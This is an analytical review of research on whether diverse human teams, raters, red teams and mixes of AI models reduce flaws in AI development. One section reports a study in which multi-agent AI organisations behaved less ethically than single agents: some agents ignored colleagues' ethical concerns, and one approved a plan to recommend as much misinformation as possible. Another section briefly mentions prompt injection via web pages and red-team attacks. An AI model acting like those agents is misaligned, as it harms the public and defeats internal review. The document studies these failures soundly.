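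Both processes correlated much more strongly with performance than diversity did. Elaboration correlated at .34 with ratings of performance and at .27 with objective measures. A correlation of .27 would mean that about 64 per cent of the teams that made more use of their information succeeded, against 36 per cent of the rest. Categorisation and elaboration correlated at −.58, which means that divided teams made much less use of what their members knew.

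The figure of −.58 needs some caution because few of the underlying studies measured categorisation directly. Reineke and colleagues used low cohesion or commitment as a substitute, usually measured by questionnaires that team members filled in. Someone who likes a team may rate both its cohesion and its communication highly, which would exaggerate the link between them.

In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues focused on demographic diversity and pooled 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They found more categorisation in more diverse teams, but no support for a link between diversity and elaboration. Reineke and colleagues may have missed the link with categorisation because their estimates for gender, age and ethnicity each rested on about 1,000 teams or fewer, too few to detect a correlation of .05 reliably. Neither meta-analysis found that demographic diversity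 leads teams to make more use of information, although many of its advocates expect it to.

Researchers may also have tested the model poorly. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) covers 172 studies published since 2004. It found wide agreement that the two processes interact, but the studies' measures often did not match the model's claims. Most also used static designs, which cannot show a team gradually splitting into camps or learning to work together.

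### How a group can miss what its members know

Psychologists study how groups use information with an experiment called a hidden profile. The experimenters give some facts to every member of a group and each of the remaining facts to only one member. The shared facts favour the wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the remaining facts.

For example, suppose that a security engineer, a researcher and a lawyer must choose between versions A and B of a model. There are three points in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally important, so B is the better choice. The experimenters distribute the points as follows:

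| Person | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Researcher | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Lawyer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| All three together | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each person knows three points for A and two for B, so all three arrive preferring A. The discussion then tends to confirm their preference. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any given point they know, the chance that someone mentions a shared point is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a point that only the lawyer knows. All three will see that B is better only if each mentions the point that only they know, and the chance of that is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent.

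Hiring people from different professions can create this situation, because each newcomer knows things that nobody else does. With two engineers, two researchers and two lawyers, each as likely to speak as before, the chance that all three points come up rises to about 26 per cent. Keeping the original three people but making each twice as likely to speak would raise it to about 51 per cent.

In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, and the difference was two standard deviations, very large for a psychological experiment. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Groups also made better decisions when they mentioned a larger proportion of the facts that only one member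 knew.

These figures do not show how often real teams make wrong decisions, because experimenters design the shared facts to mislead. At work, the facts that everyone knows usually support the right decision. The danger for an AI developer is in the exceptions, such as a model that passes every standard test but has one odd result that only one researcher has seen.

In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the inferior option even though the experimenters gave members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions. This suggests that groups in laboratory studies choose badly not only because volunteers make little effort or want different things. Getting members to share what they know may not be enough either, because people tend to give more weight to information that supports the choice they already favour.

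The kind of task may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* used student discussions of a murder mystery to test the idea that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Reviewers judging whether a model is safe enough to release have no such answer to look for, whereas engineers hunting for a memory error can expect to find the error and prove it.

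A manager can also change how a group discusses a decision without replacing anyone. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more emotional conflict, which might make the decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the technique helps less when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer.

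### Disagreement and psychological safety

There is only weak evidence that a mixed team benefits from arguing about its work, as distinct from personal quarrels. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, describes how estimates of the link between disagreement about the task and performance have changed. De Dreu and Weingart's 2003 meta-analysis put it at −.23, from 25 correlations. In 2012, de Wit and colleagues put it at −.01, from 95.

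In their own update, Yuan and colleagues studied conflict over tasks, personal relationships, who should do what, and status, and found that all four were associated with worse performance. The associations for task and relationship conflict varied considerably between situations. It is also unclear whether conflict causes poor performance, because people have more to argue about when a project is in trouble. These results undermine the assumption that more argument means better work, but they do not show that a safety specialist should keep quiet.

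People who notice a flaw may be more likely to report it when their team has psychological safety, the shared belief that members can admit a mistake or disagree without suffering for it. Wallrich and colleagues planned to test whether diverse teams benefit more when psychological safety is high. They could not, because few studies reported it and those that did all found good levels, which left no teams with low psychological safety for comparison.

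They cite individual studies in which psychological safety strengthened the link between diversity and performance, and one study with mixed results. They also found that the link was less positive in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. This might mean that diverse teams do better when members can challenge their superiors, but the countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

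### What "performance" leaves out

Wallrich and colleagues classify performance as general performance, creativity and innovation, or productivity. Their sources include a study of software quality in global development teams, an outcome closer to security than most, but the overall average combines it with company profits and sports results. In the studies that Reinert and colleagues reviewed, 60 per cent of the measures of effectiveness came from surveys, which miss thefts and flaws that nobody has detected.

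Some behaviour that makes a model safer may lower a team's performance rating. If reviewers delay a release for a month to investigate a suspicious test result, a manager who measures productivity by deadlines will rate them lower. A team that ignores the result and releases on time will look better, unless the model later does harm.

Secrecy can also conflict with performance. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that sharing information was associated with better performance under all the conditions compared. But telling more colleagues how a company protects its model weights increases the number of people who could help someone steal them.

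When failures are rare, a tiny correlation can conceal a large difference in risk. Suppose that 1 per cent of teams suffer a serious failure each year, that half of all teams are diverse, and that diversity has a correlation of −.042 with failure. About 0.6 per cent of the diverse teams would then fail, against 1.4 per cent of the others. The diverse teams would have less than half the risk, even though the correlation is much weaker than the .1 that Wallrich and colleagues treat as substantial.

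Nobody knows whether the correlation for ordinary performance also holds for such failures, and studies of the usual size are too small to show this. The studies in Reinert and colleagues' review had an average of 85 teams. If 1 per cent of teams had a failure each year, 85 teams would have fewer than one a year on average. Reliably detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.6 and 1.4 per cent in a single year would require about 2,200 diverse teams and as many uniform ones.

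## Experiments on who builds the system

Researchers can give many people the same small task and count their ordinary mistakes, rather than wait for thousands of teams to fail. They can also randomly assign working conditions, such as data quality, to learn whether those conditions affect the results. They cannot assign an engineer's gender or upbringing, so differences between groups of people could have other explanations, even within an experiment.

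### Biased programmers or biased data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked whether algorithms make biased predictions because of the people who write them or the data. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details in a job application. The programs then made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people. The researchers could check these against real scores from the OECD's international survey of adult skills.

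The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The control group received biased training data, and a second group received representative data. The other two groups received the same biased data as the control group, but one also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other got that reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

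In the experiment's public registration, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* (2019), Cowgill and Dell'Acqua described the biased data as a convenience sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. A program trained on such a sample would tend to underrate women. To test for this, the researchers gave each program pairs of applicants who differed only in gender and compared the predictions. They also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy within each group.

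Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from greater effort, because engineers with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less scattered rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

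Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found none that engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did so. This counts against the idea that a woman will write fairer code because she notices what men overlook. But about 116 of the 400 engineers (29 per cent) were women, and comparing them with 284 men would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. About 20 engineers (5 per cent) were Black or Latino, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Each engineer also worked alone, so the experiment could not test whether a woman on a team would lead her colleagues to write different code.

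However, two male engineers' errors were more likely to match than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy. By the averaging formula given earlier, the size of this gain depends on the correlations between errors, but the four-page paper reports neither the gain nor the correlations. If the correlation were 0.9 between two men's errors and 0.8 between a man's and a woman's, averaging would remove 5 per cent of the variance of individual errors for the two men and 10 per cent for the mixed pair.

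The prediction errors of male and female programmers cannot be entirely uncorrelated, although the paper describes what the second gender adds as "uncorrelated information". When someone does far better at mathematics than their biography suggests, almost every program will predict too low a score. The difference between mixed and single-gender pairs is therefore probably smaller than the wording implies. Averaging predictions also leaves any shared bias in place, and most of the bias in this experiment came from the data.

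The finding about averaging needs replication more than the others. The public registration lists accuracy as the primary outcome and includes a planned comparison between men and other engineers, but does not mention correlated errors. About four fifths of the engineers were on a university bootcamp, and men who did their homework with male friends might have made the same mistakes. The researchers did adapt their design to limit cheating. The study also represented teams by averaging two people's predictions. Colleagues working together might correct each other's mistakes, or the more confident one might persuade the other to drop a better idea.

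VentureBeat misinterpreted the study's findings and later corrected the headline and text of its article, but it still uses a page title that describes white men as the worst at reducing AI bias. The researchers found no such difference between individuals.

This evidence suggests that an AI developer that wanted less biased predictions would do better to improve its data before changing its staff. The result is harder to extend to alignment in general, because the engineers had a correct answer for every person in their training data, whereas the developers of a frontier model often cannot say in advance what the right behaviour would be.

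### Student pairs and a loan system

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied the stage before coding, when a team decides what a system should do. They gave 54 software students, working in pairs, a scenario in which a fictional bank planned to use AI to assess credit risk and approve loans. Each pair had about an hour to rate 24 "user stories", which are short descriptions of a feature from a user's point of view. Eight stories promoted fair treatment, eight were neutral and eight risked unfair treatment, including one that proposed extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods.

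A rating of 4 meant high priority, and a rating of 1 meant the bank should not build the feature. The researchers counted a pair as diverse if at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+. The table shows the average number of decisions per pair.

| Decision | 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs | 14 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a fair story top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Rejected an unfair story | 5.23 | 4.29 |
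| Total of these two | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Gave a fair story a middle rating | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Gave an unfair story a middle rating | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Rejected a fair story or gave an unfair one top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected more unfair features but gave top priority to fewer fair ones. They made the fair choice on about 43 per cent of the 16 relevant stories, compared with 41 per cent for the other pairs. If the 13 diverse pairs had made six fewer fair choices in total, they would have had no lead.

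Despite their extra rejections, the diverse pairs seem to have approved just as many harmful features as the other pairs. If the pairs rated every story, the figures in the table imply that diverse pairs gave top priority to about 1.46 unfair stories each, and the other pairs to about 1.42. The diverse pairs differed in rejecting outright what the others gave a 2 or a 3, which might only delay a feature. Calculated the same way, total errors come to 2.23 for diverse pairs and 2.21 for the others, so even the direction of the small difference in the last row is uncertain.

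Magalhães and colleagues ran no statistical test, because they judged their sample too small. With 13 pairs in one group and 14 in the other, a test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations. They assigned partners at random, but formed the two groups afterwards from questionnaire answers about sexual orientation, which they chose because it split the pairs almost evenly. The questionnaire also covered gender, race, disability, neurodivergence and social background, and the two groups could have differed in any of these.

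Another problem is that the study's definition would count two gay students as a diverse pair, even though both have the same orientation. The study therefore compares pairs that include an LGBTQ person with pairs that do not, so any real difference might come from that person's views rather than from the mix of orientations.

The written comments give some support to the researchers' interpretation. Diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and about reaching agreement through debate, while other pairs more often weighed fairness against profit and project goals. Four of the other pairs chose not to comment, which makes the comparison less certain. The data justify a larger experiment on whether diversity promotes fairness, but not the claim in the paper's title that it does.

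### Teams of AI agents

In both experiments, people made the decisions. AI agents now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so the question of who builds a system has to cover models as well as people. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-behaved agents always behave well as a group. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

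The researchers built "AI organizations", in which agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal, and compared each one with a single agent running on the same model. In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten tasks were for a consultancy whose agents exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. These ten tasks were based on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were for a software team, in which a project manager gave parts of the task to coding agents, who then approved each other's work.

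One software task was to write code that recommended the news articles likely to attract the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to write code that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both tasks by running the finished code and counting the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed. For the consultancy, another model scored each proposal against principles from Claude's constitution, a public document on how Anthropic intends its models to behave.

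The organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe a request from a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory, and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on scales from 0 to 1. An organisation of agents using the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

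The gap varied with the task and the model. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents' average, so a negative figure for ethics means the organisations behaved worse.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
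| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

Changing to the newer model almost closed the gap in two of the three settings. In the third, single agents and organisations became more ethical by about the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their organisations were less effective than single agents.

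The gap may exist because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but leaving out all refusals reduced the gap for Opus 4.1 by only 22 per cent. The scoring model may also have been wrong, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. They also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. The model's scores were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were ordinary online workers, not specialists in ethics or law.

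Part of the result is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the software tasks so that no solution could achieve both the best business score and the best ethics score. A group that pursued its stated goal more competently might therefore score lower on ethics without being any more willing to do harm. The result shows what happens when the goals conflict, but not how often they conflict at work.

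The agents' messages suggest that competence was only part of the explanation. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the purpose of the proposal. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the plan without comment. These failures came after someone had noticed the problem, when it had to be raised and acted on.

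The researchers also varied the make-up of the consultancy across 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents. Changing the balance of specialists and generalists, or who could write to whom, had little effect on the scores. Ethics scores rose and business scores fell as the share of agents with harmless instructions increased relative to agents told to ignore ethics. Adding simple review steps did not close the gap between organisations and single agents.

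Human teams may behave differently. A person who objects to a project can resign or go to a regulator, and colleagues may find it harder to ignore someone they see every day. The experiment applies more directly to AI developers that give work to groups of agents. Testing each model separately is not enough to establish that a group of models will follow the same rules.

### Models that make the same mistakes

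In each comparison, the agents had different job titles but ran on the same model. A developer could try to build a more mixed team by combining models from several companies, but whether this works depends on how often those models fail on the same tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too.

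The better the models were, the more their errors matched. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models agreed on a wrong answer, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. A developer that chooses the strongest model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses a measure of similarity that adjusts for chance agreement, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capability increased.

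A model is worse at reviewing another model when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against the answers of another model. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. A model that reviews code could miss a flaw for the same reason.

Two experiments from 2026 measured shared failures in code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program independently. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, given a set of radar points. N-version programming runs several versions of a program at once and takes a majority vote, so that one version's mistake does no harm. Knight and Leveson found that their programmers'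 versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In the new experiment, 23 models working through five coding tools attempted the task in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening of 200 tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

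Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would contain them. Using different coding tools did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of those from different tools.

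Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three failed on an average of 131. The gain came largely from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of the single programs' failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, but nearly a third of the groups failed on some, because at least two of their members had made the same mistake.

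In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a broader set of tasks, consisting of 224 short programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which suggests that an independent group would have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

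Mixing models therefore helps, but less than half as much as one would expect from a simple calculation. The choice of models also mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the requests. Both experiments used small, precisely specified problems with correct answers. Nobody knows whether models fail together more or less often on the open-ended work of training and testing another model.

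### When one model does most of the work

A company could employ engineers from many professions and countries and still have a uniform team if they all relied on one model. Suppose that the errors of two engineers working alone have a correlation of 0.2. If both accept the same model's answer, unchanged, for three quarters of their decisions, their errors on those decisions will be identical. If errors are typically the same size across all decisions, the overall correlation rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.8. The company would then gain no more from having both engineers than from having two who worked without the model and whose errors had a correlation of 0.8.

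The calculation assumes that the engineers do not check the model's work. If they do, differences in their training could help them notice different flaws. Their variety would then matter more for review than for writing code, and most where people have the time and authority to reject the model's output. Having each engineer phrase requests differently seems a poor substitute for such review, since wording made little difference in Nogueira and colleagues' results.

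The usual measures of diversity also become ambiguous. Five people from five professions have a Blau index of 0.80. If the company adds 20 copies of one model and counts them as a sixth category, the index falls to 0.35. If it instead divides the copies equally among the five professions, with titles such as "security engineer" or "lawyer", the index stays at 0.80, even though the copies add only one new source of errors. The higher figure would be misleading, because changing the mix of roles made little difference in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

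The simple model of leaks assumed that people leak independently, but copies of one AI model share weaknesses. If hidden instructions on a web page can trick one copy into sending out a secret, they can probably trick most of the others that read the page. Adding models from other companies would reduce this risk, but unless the developer can run those models on its own computers, it would have to send its code to another company, perhaps a competitor, for review.

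People still decide what the models should build, and many shared failures begin with those decisions. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors in their experiment to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A geometry specialist might have prevented some of them by adding one sentence about the circle, which would have helped every model. The student pairs also worked on deciding what to build. Choosing data, which mattered most to the 400 engineers, comes before any code too. As models write more of the code, the case for a mix of disciplines is probably strongest for the people who write specifications, select data and review the results.

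No known experiment has tested the effect of team composition by varying both the people and the models they use. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to mixed or uniform groups, give half the groups of each kind one model and the other half several, and count the flaws that remain after review. If mixed groups did better only when they used several models, hiring a more varied staff would do little to reduce flaws at a company that relied on one model.

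## Experiments on who rates, tests and advises on models

A model trained on raters' judgements can also learn their mistakes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that developers therefore need to know when human judgement is reliable. They thought only experiments on people could establish this.

Irving and Askell wrote that raters might answer badly because they have biases or may lack the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether an injury was malpractice, for example, may take knowledge of both medicine and law. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. OpenAI noted in a post with the same title, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that people's views of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally". Irving and Askell expected the problem to grow, because a more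 capable model can give wrong answers that sound right.

Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. One system might recommend a holiday in Bali, and the other might object that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The method works only if honest arguments tend to win. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct judges' biases if the judges were good enough, but would reward systems for exploiting those biases if the judges fell below some threshold. They did not know on which side most people fall.

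They also asked whether a team of judges would do better than one. If 11 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Before adding judges, a developer needs to know how good the judges are at the kind of question they will face.

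Models could not hold such debates in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the part of the AI systems. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them believed the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not realise this. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions. Irving and Askell wanted help specifically from people who know how to design such experiments, rather than from more disciplines in general. OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to do this work full time.

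### Is alignment a social-science problem?

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Rostcheck and Scheibling argued that alignment is a social-science problem and that teams made up mainly of machine-learning experts are unlikely to solve it at scale. Teachers, therapists and parole officers regularly resolve messy conflicts with incomplete information and limited power. Rostcheck and Scheibling expected these skills to carry over to AI because models learn from human culture.

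They reported no experiment, and their inference from culture to behaviour is doubtful. A model that has learned from human writing may describe motives fluently without having them. A parole officer's methods work partly because the person on parole remembers the last meeting and wants to stay out of prison, and a model may have no comparable memory or motive. The argument justifies testing these methods but does not show that they work.

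Machine-learning researchers developed the main alignment methods that companies use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. But they also make up most of the field, so most of the progress would come from them whatever other disciplines might have achieved with the same money. According to Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute, much of the work on AI safety comes from AI companies and a few non-profits, and much of the technical part appears at computer-science conferences.

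The Edinburgh Futures Institute claims the opposite, that interdisciplinary teams developed almost all of the most effective safety tools. It means research on "responsible AI", so the two sides may be counting different tools. They may also disagree about what the field should work on. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

Newer research has made the case for including social scientists more concrete. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) draws on experiments with groups of AI agents to argue that safety research needs sociology and psychology, because agents can influence one another into misaligned behaviour. However, the usefulness of a discipline does not prove that a team needs to employ someone from it, because researchers can often borrow an idea from another field by reading its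 papers. The same study borrowed a technique from statistical physics.

### Raters from different groups

Experiments on raters come closer to what Irving and Askell wanted. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most rating tasks.

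An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority view in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. The reverse happened in 4 per cent.

The experts may have noticed harms that others missed. But they also wrote the company's guidelines for raters, so they may instead have applied its rules more strictly. Majority voting could also explain part of the gap, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe would still count as safe. A company could catch more of the experts' cases without changing its raters by acting when, for example, a third of them object, though it would also get more false alarms.

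Aroyo and colleagues studied only ratings, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also studied models trained on ratings. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black raters, using equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by frontier developers' standards.

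In separate experiments, Ali and colleagues varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreements and the training method. They compared DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The table shows how each change affected the scores. Negative figures for toxicity and positive figures for emotional awareness are improvements. The last four figures are differences between the effects they reported.

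| Change | Outcome | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
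| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | −0.203 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | −0.139 |

Changing the raters changed the models, but for toxicity the raters' gender mattered less than every technical choice in the table. The advantage of using all ratings over unanimous ones is probably exaggerated, because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers and leaving those out removes most of the data. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote. The amount of data does not explain this difference, because both methods leave about the same number of labels. Voting seems to discard useful information about how strongly people objected.

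The experiment cannot show which group's raters are better. Black and conservative raters had given the same answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but if it rates emotional awareness similarly to White liberals, models trained on White liberals' ratings would score well for that reason alone.

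Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that balanced its raters by gender, ethnicity and politics would therefore still know little about how any one of them would judge an answer.

Training a model on a different group's toxicity ratings did not significantly change its emotional awareness, and training it on a different group's ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change its toxicity. This weakens the case that more varied raters would improve alignment in general. Raters can correct only the problems they can see, and an answer that deceives its readers may look fine to raters from every group.

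A reward model learns raters' preferences and then stands in for the raters during training, which adds another step where a group's views can be lost. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that how well a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the choice of model rather than on the demographic group. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Switching to a better model may therefore improve the match for most groups but leave the same groups with the worst match.

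Collecting detailed feedback from many groups is expensive, as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) points out, and training on their combined judgement may still miss some groups' preferences. A cheaper option would be to tell a model to rate answers as, for example, an Asian woman of a given age. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) tested this with image ratings and reported a small and inconsistent improvement.

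*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) suggests why. Giving a model a demographic profile shifted all its ratings up or down, but the shift matched the direction in which that group really differed from the average for only 5 of 11 profiles, about what chance would produce. A developer gets less variety than the labels imply, as with the copies of one model that received different job titles.

### Who attacks the model

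Recruiting a varied red team does not ensure that the people who produce most of the attacks are varied. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 online workers, about 50 of whom produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected the kinds of attack they tried or how well those attacks worked.

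According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), subject experts, academics and staff at AI companies concentrated on different risks and explored them in more detail than generalists did. But the experts also seem to have had more time and computing power, and some used versions of the model without safety guardrails. Generalists with the same advantages might also have gone into more detail.

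Comparing exercises doesn't solve this problem, because two exercises can differ in several respects at once. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by three of these: the participants' expertise, their number (from under 100 to over 1,000), and whether they worked alone or in teams. The most direct support for adding domain experts comes from a healthcare exercise that Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) cite in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Medical professionals who joined it found critical clinical risks that technical teams had missed.

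Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled experiment on people's backgrounds. In *STAR*, they collected 8,360 conversations in which 225 people attacked a language model. Some attackers were told to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a randomly chosen group, and members of that group carried out half of these attacks. Annotators judged whether the model had broken the rule against such content.

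Members of the targeted group were not clearly better attackers. By one measure, they succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts and others in 35 per cent, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.10). When the researchers counted only violations of the rule each attacker had been told to target, members did slightly worse, at 26 per cent compared with 29 per cent.

Background made more difference to the annotators than to the attackers. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, against 38 per cent for other annotators (p = 0.01). For hate speech, the figures were 50 and 40 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had annotators from both inside and outside the targeted group, so differences between conversations could explain part of the gap. There is also no independent standard for who was right, although Weidinger and colleagues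 argue that people have relevant expertise in recognising insults to their own group. On this evidence, a developer that can recruit only a few people from such a group would do better to have them judge the results than carry out the attacks.

A red team's instructions may affect what it finds more than its membership does. Weidinger and colleagues compared their red team's conversations with those from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON, and with conversations that real users had flagged. Their own attackers mostly focused on stereotypes and medical topics, as instructed. Anthropic's attackers mostly asked for help with malicious acts, and those at DEF CON often asked about the model's training or tried to extract passwords and personal data.

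About 44 per cent of user-flagged conversations fell into two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and one about software and images, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of red-team conversations. Users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, so many of these failures may have been harmless. Still, three very different groups of people all paid little attention to common complaints, and a more varied team given the same instructions might well do so too.

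Automated testing could magnify the effects of such choices. In *Organization Matters* (2025), one practitioner argued that experts from several fields should write the first examples for automated tools to learn from. A gap in those examples could carry over into thousands of later attacks.

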